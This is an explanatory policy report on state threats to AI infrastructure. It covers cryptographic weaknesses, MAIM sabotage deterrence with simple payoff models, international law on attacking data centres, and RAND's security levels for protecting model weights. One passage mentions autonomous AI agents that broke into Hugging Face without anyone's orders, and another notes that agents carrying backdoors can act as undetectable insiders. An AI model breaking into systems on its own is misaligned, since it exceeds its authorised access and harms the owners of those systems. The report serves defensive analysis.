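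Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers to do this. According to Just Security, the makers of cURL, a free tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after people flooded them with poor reports written by AI. Once a fix is released, users have to install it. A hacker can compare the new version with the old one to see what changed, and an agent can turn that into an attack within hours.

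Leading AI developers are better placed to defend themselves than most victims because they have plenty of money, engineers and the strongest models, which their suppliers often lack. Claroty found that many building management devices run outdated software. Operators may be reluctant to interrupt cooling to update it. For now, faster attacks probably increase the danger to power, water and cooling more than to the core of a well-run training cluster.

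Basic defences still work against agents. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, who tested ARTEX, told Sabin that such tools search for weaknesses far faster than people can, but can only find weaknesses that exist. Vapor Panda's agents avoided machines with intrusion-detection software, which suggests that the software was still an obstacle.

### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company made its discovery separately and told the US government before the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the algorithms or explain the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum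 computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards by the middle of 2027.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance. Outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are for AI companies without knowing which algorithms are affected and how much computing an attack would need.

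Cryptography protects those companies in two main ways. The first is encryption, which scrambles data that travels between offices, data centres and customers. A state that broke the encryption could read any traffic it had recorded, including any passwords or model weights in it. Switching to a stronger method protects future traffic but not existing recordings.

Digital signatures prove where software comes from. The maker signs an update with a secret key, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing the update. An attacker who could forge signatures could pass off malware as a genuine update for a chip, server or cooling system without breaking into the maker, but would still need a way to deliver it. In the Axios incident, the North Korea-linked hackers would have had to steal OpenAI's certificate to pass off malware as OpenAI's software. Forged signatures would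 also weaken the protection that IAPS recommends for checkpoints, since a saboteur could alter the weights and sign them again.

Replacing the cryptography in a web browser is fairly easy, but equipment that checks updates with a built-in key may need a visit from an engineer or new hardware. Rivals also now know that there are weaknesses to find. Two companies found some independently, so a state with comparable models might too, and it would have no obligation to announce them.

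## What holds states back from sabotaging each other's AI projects?

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project risks retaliation, may delay the project only briefly, and could lose access it was using to spy. International law also forbids the most destructive operations, though states disagree about whether it forbids milder ones. Governments rarely explain why they decided against a covert attack, so outsiders can't tell which of these reasons matters most. Most of the writing on the subject is argument, with a few simple models and exercises.

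Much of the discussion about restraint concerns a crisis that hasn't happened yet, in which one state is close to building superintelligence. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage such a project before it could succeed. They called the resulting standoff, in which each state holds back from trying to build superintelligence because the others can wreck its project, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

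### How MAIM is supposed to work

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a forecast that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone had superintelligence. They would therefore use force to prevent this, through cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on chips and power supplies.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why such a fear might be reasonable. A state with exclusive access to superhuman scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would not feel safe just because the United States said it would use superintelligence peacefully.

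They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. If this compressed ten years of progress into one, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. The developer might also lose control of what it built, which would alarm its allies as well as its rivals.

A rival would not have to start with bombs. The MAIM paper describes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps:

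| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out how close the rival is to superintelligence |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly corrupt or slow a training run |
| Overt cyberattack | Shut down a data centre or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data centre |
| Wider hostilities | Attack targets that have nothing to do with AI |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives two reasons for starting with milder methods. The rival gets a chance to back down, and an attacker who doesn't know which methods will work can test the milder ones before escalating. The institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

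Some of the measures proposed to keep the standoff stable need no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance which projects would provoke sabotage, let each other verify what their data centres are doing, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as an escalation. The original paper recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

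The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would retaliate. MAIM instead involves attacking before a rival finishes its AI project, so Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less reassuring because, within six months of their essay, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

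Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) was a prediction or a recommendation. A co-author of the MAIM paper replied in the comments that it was both, since large AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage and states should keep them that way.

### When a threat is enough

A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat of sabotage would have to be. Suppose that a state values superintelligence at V, that a sabotaged attempt would cost it L, and that holding back is worth 0. If p is the chance that rivals successfully sabotage the attempt, the state's expected gain from trying is:

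(1 − p) × V − p × L

The threat deters the state only if this is less than zero, which means that:

p > V ÷ (V + L)

The numbers here are purely illustrative:

| Value of success (V) | Cost of a sabotaged attempt (L) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | More than 67% |
| 100 | 5 | More than 95% |
| 100 | 100 | More than 50% |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

To sabotage a project, rivals have to detect it, be willing to attack it, and succeed. If the chances of these are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, or about 50 per cent. Each chance is fairly high, but the combined risk would deter a state only if it stood to lose about as much from a sabotaged attempt as it would gain from success.

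Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that the loss would be so large. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. If the two outcomes are equally bad, L is zero and no threat of sabotage will work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less threatening methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn how hostile it was. Slowing a project and learning about it are real benefits, but they don't answer the objection that the threat wouldn't prevent the attempt.

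The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. If it fears that a rival will then win the race, holding back costs it some amount D, and the condition becomes:

p > (V + D) ÷ (V + L)

With V = 10, L = 5 and D = 3, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 87 per cent to deter the state. If D is as large as L, even certain sabotage leaves the state no worse off for trying. Inspections could help, because a state that can see its rival holding back has less to fear from doing the same. The pressure to race may still grow. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as they get closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks.

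Leaders' willingness to sabotage a rival's AI project depends partly on what they believe AGI would bring. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. Leaders who accept this have less reason to race or to sabotage a rival that is ahead, and weaker threats might be enough to restrain them.

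Leaders don't simply maximise expected gains. MIRI notes that a cautious government might abandon a project with a high chance of failure even if the expected gains justified going ahead. A frightened or ambitious one might take a risk that the expected gains didn't justify.

### Where to draw the line

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, so a state can keep taking small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". If AI systems do 60 per cent of a developer's research one year and 70 per cent the next, it is hard for a rival to tell in which year it should attack.

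Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest the intelligence recursion as one red line, for example thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI considers that too late, because a developer might already be using the same AI systems to write ordinary software and could switch them to AI research or cyber weapons without building anything new.

MIRI also doubts that an earlier line based on a model's capabilities would work. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, even if nobody designed it for that. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and a model can improve after training if they give it better tools. A line strict enough to be safe might therefore rule out much ordinary AI development.

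Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested this threat. Most areas of law also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack "AGI" would be too vague, and want states to clarify their limits through continuing talks.

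The example of American infrastructure is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows whether rivals would have attacked the power grid if the threat had been different. A nationwide blackout would also be obvious to both governments, whereas only the developer knows how much of its research is automated. Two states could therefore agree on the wording of a limit and still disagree about whether one of them had crossed it.

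### Seeing what a rival is doing

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread a project over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that the largest data centres could easily be built underground, because of their size and heat. But the Gulf strikes have already led the United Arab Emirates to consider building some data centres underground.

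The MAIM paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a dangerous project until it can recognise one, and it can't recognise one without the inspections the threat is supposed to secure. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. That looks more like blackmail and would be harder to justify.

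Sabotage also depends on rivals having enough time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to notice and respond. MIRI warns that it could happen too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say monitoring would still help in that case, because it would let states agree on earlier limits.

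MAIM's defenders also argue that critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Even without MAIM, they say, governments would spy on each other, misjudge each other's progress and consider attacking. This is partly fair, but a state that has publicly promised to attack a dangerous project may find it harder to wait for better intelligence than one that has not.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips in data centres. These are easier to monitor and attack than automated research. But the world would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least have to wait for them. MIRI doesn't object to force in principle. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries enforcing a halt should be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter".

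### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A threat of sabotage is credible only if the attacker can carry it out. MIRI expects most attacks to delay a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance throughout training and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Malware that destroyed hardware would be hard to spread across machines of different designs at different companies, and staff could limit the damage by cutting the power. MIRI cites an estimate that even Stuxnet affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the one quantitative model of attacks on computing, even bombing dozens of sites delayed the victim by only about one to five years.

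The record of cyber operations supports some of this scepticism. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, identifies three characteristics that have confined most of these operations to tactical uses. AI will probably change all three, though not equally, so past failures may not reliably predict what attackers can do next.

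Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI developers' hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in a few enormous buildings, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that developers would rather spend on research. The weaknesses make serious disruption plausible, but they don't show that sabotage is nearly certain to succeed, which the deterrence condition requires when the prize is very large.

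The attacker must also be willing to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as unthinkable. Leaders might not realise that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, or might be too unsure of it to act. China could threaten an attack and the United States could mistake the threat for a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. They expect Chinese analysts to understand the stakes as well as American ones do. Norms can also change. A peace based on the threat of mutual destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But presidents and party leaders decide whether to launch the attacks these agencies prepare, and they also have to consider what the victim would do next.

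### How it could get out of hand

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore argue that the victim might be able to deter the saboteur. If China thought an attack on an American AI project could lead to nuclear war, it might prefer to risk American domination.

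In a hypothetical example, an attacker values stopping a rival's AI project at 100, has a 90 per cent chance of success and would lose 1,000 in a war. The expected gain is 90, so the attack is worth launching only if the chance of war is below 9 per cent. A rival that knows this can protect its project by making the chance of war seem slightly higher than that.

Wildeford and Delaney consider whether the United States should try to prevent sabotage of its AI projects by promising massive retaliation, strengthening its defences and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would be if the rivals lacked good communication. They also point out that an American president who slowed AI development because of a Chinese threat might look weak, even if slowing down was sensible.

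MIRI argues that if sabotage causes too little delay, a state that wants to deter its rivals will have to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This raises L, what a state loses if its attempt is sabotaged, but also makes war more likely. Research on deterrence suggests that threats to make an action fail are usually more stable than threats to punish it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that war is a danger but argue that the danger would be worse without an escalation ladder, a series of steps short of war. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it saw no smaller step that could stop a rival. Small attacks could also serve as warnings if talks failed.

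This assumes that the victim understands the warning, but a covert attack that looks like a faulty chip gives none. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution because developers would fear sabotage whoever carried it out. Developers can fear sabotage in general without attribution, but one that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, can't tell what to stop doing to prevent another attack. It might also blame and retaliate against the wrong country.

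### Break-ins that look like attacks

MAIM would require states to watch each other's AI projects closely, and breaking into the projects' networks may be the best way to do that. This creates a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, so each responds and both end up less safe.

Espionage is harder to separate from sabotage in cyberspace, because spies and saboteurs break in the same way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes attack in cyberspace as a "lesser included case of espionage". A satellite can photograph a missile silo without being able to destroy it, but an intruder who can read the files on a training cluster has usually done most of the work needed to damage the cluster.

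Suppose a government finds foreign intruders in its leading developer's network. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they are only watching, and a 10 per cent chance that they are about to wreck a project worth 100. Waiting then has an expected loss of 10, so the government will be tempted by any response with a smaller expected loss, including an attack of its own. That response could start a conflict, even though the intruders were probably there to check that no conflict was necessary. The intruder might also be an autonomous agent that broke in without anyone's orders, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

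Defences can look threatening as well. A developer that moves its chips underground and tightens security may be worried about thieves, but a rival state may conclude that it is preparing to race in secret. MAIM's supporters therefore advise against drastic protection. Developers who followed that advice would stay exposed to the rival state and might leave weaknesses for criminals to use.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals would gain little by launching one. They draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

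Both proposals borrow from nuclear strategy, but the comparison fits neither of them well. During the Cold War, missiles in submarines were hard to destroy, which reduced the temptation to strike first, while cities remained vulnerable, which kept both sides cautious. An AI data centre is both the threat a rival fears and the target it would attack. Protecting it therefore removes the reason to strike first, but also the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

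### Games that end in sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In the simplest version, a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other.

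The following numbers illustrate this kind of game. Each cell gives the American result and then the Chinese one:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. China faces the same payoffs, so each side does better by sabotaging whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage and get 1, though both would get 3 if they cooperated.

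States cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other again, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Secret sabotage weakens that restraint, since the victim may not know it has been sabotaged. The belief that the first to reach superintelligence will win permanently also weakens it, because a permanent winner need not fear later retaliation.

Root's one-round game ends in actual sabotage, whereas MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will be enough. MIRI reports something similar from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides' AI projects continued more slowly. The MIRI analyst had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. There were few games, and their results depend on what the organisers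 assumed sabotage could do.

RAND runs a larger series of exercises called Day After AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Each scenario combines an immediate national security crisis with a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the US National Security Advisor leads participants in working out what the crisis means and how the government should respond. In one scenario, Cyber Surprise, participants favoured acquiring or disrupting the rival's model.

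A retreat held by RAND and the Sunnylands estate in California in May 2026 also included a "cyber surprise" exercise. Attendees included senior security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of several top AI labs (Sunnylands, 2026). They might advise a president in a real crisis, so their preferences matter more than those of most players. But nobody in an exercise faces real retaliation, which probably makes aggressive options more attractive.

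A state that is behind may often do better to steal a rival's model than to sabotage it. Stealing the weights narrows the gap without destroying anything, and the state can keep its access if nobody notices. One of the MAIM paper's authors wrote in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article that theft is itself arguably a form of maiming, because it removes the rival's advantage.

### What CNAS proposed

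The CNAS report, published in August 2026, drew attention because of headlines about bombing China. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that its author, Jacob Stokes, called for the United States to prepare for measures up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres.

The CNAS report's summary is milder, and none of its nine recommendations mentions strikes. One is to run an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and notes that the American and Chinese leaders agreed at their May 2026 meeting to set up further talks.

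The more aggressive options covered in the press do appear in the report. Wilkins quotes its observation that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also writes that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes's warning that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

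Stokes therefore wants officials to study these options, including strikes before China has AGI, but does not recommend using them now. Critics think even this goes too far. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called it the height of recklessness to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. Planning can help officials work out how much intelligence a president would need before acting. But if Beijing learns of the plans, it has a reason to protect its data centres and make plans of its own.

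### When sabotage counts as force

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force. Governments agree that bombing a data centre is a use of force. Many of them judge cyber operations by their scale and effects, asking whether a conventional operation with similar results would be a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by independent legal experts, organised by a NATO-affiliated centre, takes the same approach. The manual is not itself legally binding, but government lawyers often consult it.

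Applying this approach to AI gives clear answers only at the extremes:

| Peacetime operation | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Espionage, not force |
| Corrupting a training run without damaging equipment | Probably not force, but some states leave this open |
| Shutting down a data centre for several days | Disputed |
| Destroying generators or transformers with malware | Probably force |
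| Bombing the building | Force |

The *Tallinn Manual* treats Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke machinery. France does not rule out that an operation with no physical effects could also be a use of force, depending on factors such as who carried it out and what it targeted. On that view, wrecking a military AI model might count as one even if the chips still worked.

An operation that falls short of force may still be illegal. France considers that another state violates French sovereignty by breaking into French computer systems. The British government said in 2018 that no specific rule against violating sovereignty applies to cyber operations. So if a state secretly entered an AI company's network and damaged nothing, France would call it unlawful, but Britain might not. Both would object if the intruder used the access to coerce their governments over decisions that states are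 entitled to make for themselves, because international law separately prohibits coercive intervention.

A state may use force in self-defence after an armed attack. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. A cyberattack that destroyed a few transformers at an American data centre might therefore justify a forceful response under the American position but not under the court's.

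MAIM raises a harder problem, because the saboteur would attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could be an act of war, and that sabotage would be a proportionate defence. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

Current law offers little support for Hendrycks and Khoja's position. Many states accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack. Under the traditional standard, which comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline*, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. A training run with months left would not meet that standard. In 1981, Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States,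 voted unanimously to condemn the strike.

States can also respond to an illegal act with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that stop short of force. But no treaty forbids a country from training a powerful AI, so its rivals have no breach to respond to. If states agreed to limit training, a state that broke the agreement would give the others a legal basis for some kinds of sabotage, though still not for bombing.

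### Data centres as targets in war

Once a war has begun, international law limits what a state may attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but uses a similar definition.

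A data centre that runs an army's targeting software would usually qualify as a military target, even if most of its customers were civilians. The attacker would still have to take precautions and call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. A cloud data centre used to plan strikes may also store hospital records and process payments, and the attacker may not know which servers do what. Lawyers generally count injuries and physical damage to civilian property as harm, but they disagree about how far to count the loss of online services.

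Iran justified its strikes on Amazon's data centres by citing the company's support for the US military, but that support alone does not make all of Amazon's buildings lawful targets. Iran would have to show that each site it hit contributed to military action, and that it had weighed the harm to civilians. Russia's claim that Ukrainian forces were using the data centres it bombed raises the same questions.

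A training run for a future superintelligence is a harder case. The data centre might have no military customers, and the model might be months from being useful to anyone. An attacker could argue that the government intended to use the model for war, since the protocol covers an object's purpose as well as its current use. But the military advantage of an attack has to be definite, and a guess about what a model will be able to do probably doesn't meet that standard. The United States defines military targets more broadly than most states and includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as major exports that pay for a war. A very profitable AI industry might fit that description, and the same argument would then apply to American data centres.

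States also disagree about which cyber operations are "attacks" in this legal sense, and so which ones must spare civilian targets. Israel counts an operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. France also counts operations that stop equipment from providing its service, even temporarily, if someone has to act to restore it. The International Committee of the Red Cross also treats disabling a computer as an attack. If malware shut down a civilian data centre's cooling for a day and left the chips unharmed, France would probably apply the rules on attacks and Israel would not.

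States have a similar dispute over deleting checkpoints. Israel doesn't regard data as an object, so in its view erasing a civilian company's model would not be an attack on a civilian object unless the operation was also likely to cause physical harm. France treats civilian data such as bank and medical records as protected, and this protection might also cover model weights.

China has been wary of applying the law of war to cyberspace, arguing that doing so could encourage states to fight there. In 2021, China, the United States, Russia and 22 other countries noted in a UN report that the law of war applies in armed conflict, and recalled principles such as proportionality. They agreed only that they needed to study further how and when those principles apply to states' use of computers.

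## How can AI infrastructure be protected against a state?

No known defence would reliably keep a determined great power out of an AI company. But a company can make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect, and can prepare to recover quickly if one succeeds. Most published work on AI security is about stopping thieves from copying model weights. Measures against theft also prevent some kinds of sabotage, though a few would make an outage harder to fix.

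### RAND's five levels

Security is usually judged on a scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a system should withstand, and lists the minimum measures for reaching that level. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
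|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
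| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

At SL3, a company has to assume the attacker is already inside, perhaps as an employee. Staff can't open the weights directly, so they use a simple program that runs the model without letting them copy the weights. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. At SL4, the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most important points, because state hackers may have many zero-days. It also bans unauthorised devices and vets its investors.

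SL5 requires supervision for everyone who enters the room where the model weights are stored. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The SL4 and SL5 lists are therefore a compromise between their views.

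### Where companies stand

AI companies publish little about their defences, partly because the details would help attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its newest model, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, a goal closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers directly to that scale and recommends roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. According to Perrigo, the Gladstone report of the same year found that neither data centres nor AI developers were secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights.

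Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which implies that none had done so when the draft appeared in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. Its threat model is an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

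Official standards are less advanced. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examines how general security standards apply to data centres that train leading models. IAPS found no standard written specifically for AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson describe their July 2026 draft as groundwork for one. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security data-centre standards for military and intelligence use, but American Security Project reported in June 2026 that they had not yet appeared.

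### What a scale for theft leaves out

RAND's 2024 report deliberately excluded data poisoning, other corruption, and disruption. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has defined equivalent security levels for corruption. They worry less about disruption because outages lose a company revenue and customers, which gives it good reason to prevent them. That incentive applies to ordinary faults, but a company may not pay to prepare for a state attack that might never come, especially if much of the harm would fall on other people.

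Protection against theft can also conflict with protection against disruption. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability. Engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. The company also couldn't recover a lost encryption key, so a saboteur who destroyed the only key would in effect destroy the weights.

Later proposals cover more than theft. In August 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national programme to protect American AI from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues also cover corruption and disruption, but let a developer choose its building requirements according to whether it fears sabotage or only theft. Two sites could therefore both aim for Security Level 5 but differ in how well they are protected against sabotage.

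### Cutting the network off

The draft SL5 standard puts training and internal research on a network with no connection to the internet. The model weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves" within that network, where only approved programs can run. This would block hackers who work entirely over the internet and prevent a flood of bogus requests from reaching a training run. It would do less against a corrupt employee or a tampered chip. Stuxnet, for example, got into an isolated network because a mole carried it there.

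An isolated network still needs new data and software. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all of it in a separate staging area until automatic screening has cleared it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. They admit that even the best screening available can't stop a sophisticated attacker from getting poisoned data through. The delay is still useful in itself. The malicious Axios releases were online for only about three hours, so a company that waited a day before using new software would have avoided them. It would also have to wait a day for urgent fixes unless it made exceptions.

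Limiting how fast data can leave makes theft harder, because model weights are so large. Suppose that the weights take up 2 terabytes:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years |

A limit of 10 kilobytes per second still lets out 2,500 tokens of text every second, at about 4 bytes per token. That is enough for a research team but not for a service with millions of customers. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

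Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing against sabotage, because a command to delete a checkpoint is tiny and travels inwards. They also don't protect research ideas, which may fit into a few pages.

### Checking machines and programs

Firmware is the software built into chips and circuit boards. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can remain after engineers reinstall the operating system or replace the disks. One defence, called remote attestation, uses a secret key built into the hardware. When the machine starts, it measures its firmware and signs the result with the key, and another computer checks the result before sending any data. This can detect altered firmware, but a chip with a backdoor in its design might still pass.

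Programs would need a valid signature to run inside a weight enclave. This rule would probably have stopped fast16, because its driver was not an approved program. It would not stop an attacker who altered a program before staff approved and signed it, so the draft also requires testing before approval.

RAND's experts strongly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server still couldn't read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips don't yet provide enough protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for some of it, and commercial products don't claim to withstand a physical attack on the chip. Developers can't fix this alone, and chipmakers need years to add the missing protections.

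After an attack, investigators can use tamper-proof logs, which an intruder can't erase even with an administrator's account, to work out when someone changed a program and which checkpoints are older than the change. Without good logs, the developer might have to distrust the whole training run. RAND includes hardware protection for logs at SL4.

### Checking people

Malicious insiders can get past many technical defences because the company has given them access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders were five times as common as those by outsiders, though these surveys don't count foreign agents separately.

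The draft SL5 standard sorts staff into five tiers. Staff in the lowest tier get baseline background checks. Those in the highest are interviewed, as are their references, and they accept close monitoring and restrictions on later jobs. Only people in the top tier could enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit two people instead of one, or deceive the second.

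Private employers can't search intelligence files or investigate people as thoroughly as governments do for security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company could reach SL5 without government help. As of June 2026, no US federal rule required background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, according to the American Security Project. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents are becoming insiders too, and vetting methods such as interviews with referees can't detect a backdoor in an agent.

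### Keeping a site running

RAND's levels include little about power and cooling. The most basic defence is to keep the operational technology that runs them off the office network and the internet, and to give it its own passwords. Staff still need to see temperatures and pressures. A data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction, can send these readings out without letting commands in. But contractors then have to visit the site to fix faults they could once have fixed remotely.

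Separating a data centre's control systems from its office network would block an intruder who got in through an employee's email, but not one who tampered with a pump before it left the factory. Operators therefore also need safety cut-offs that work without the network and, at sites with the most densely packed hardware, without waiting for staff.

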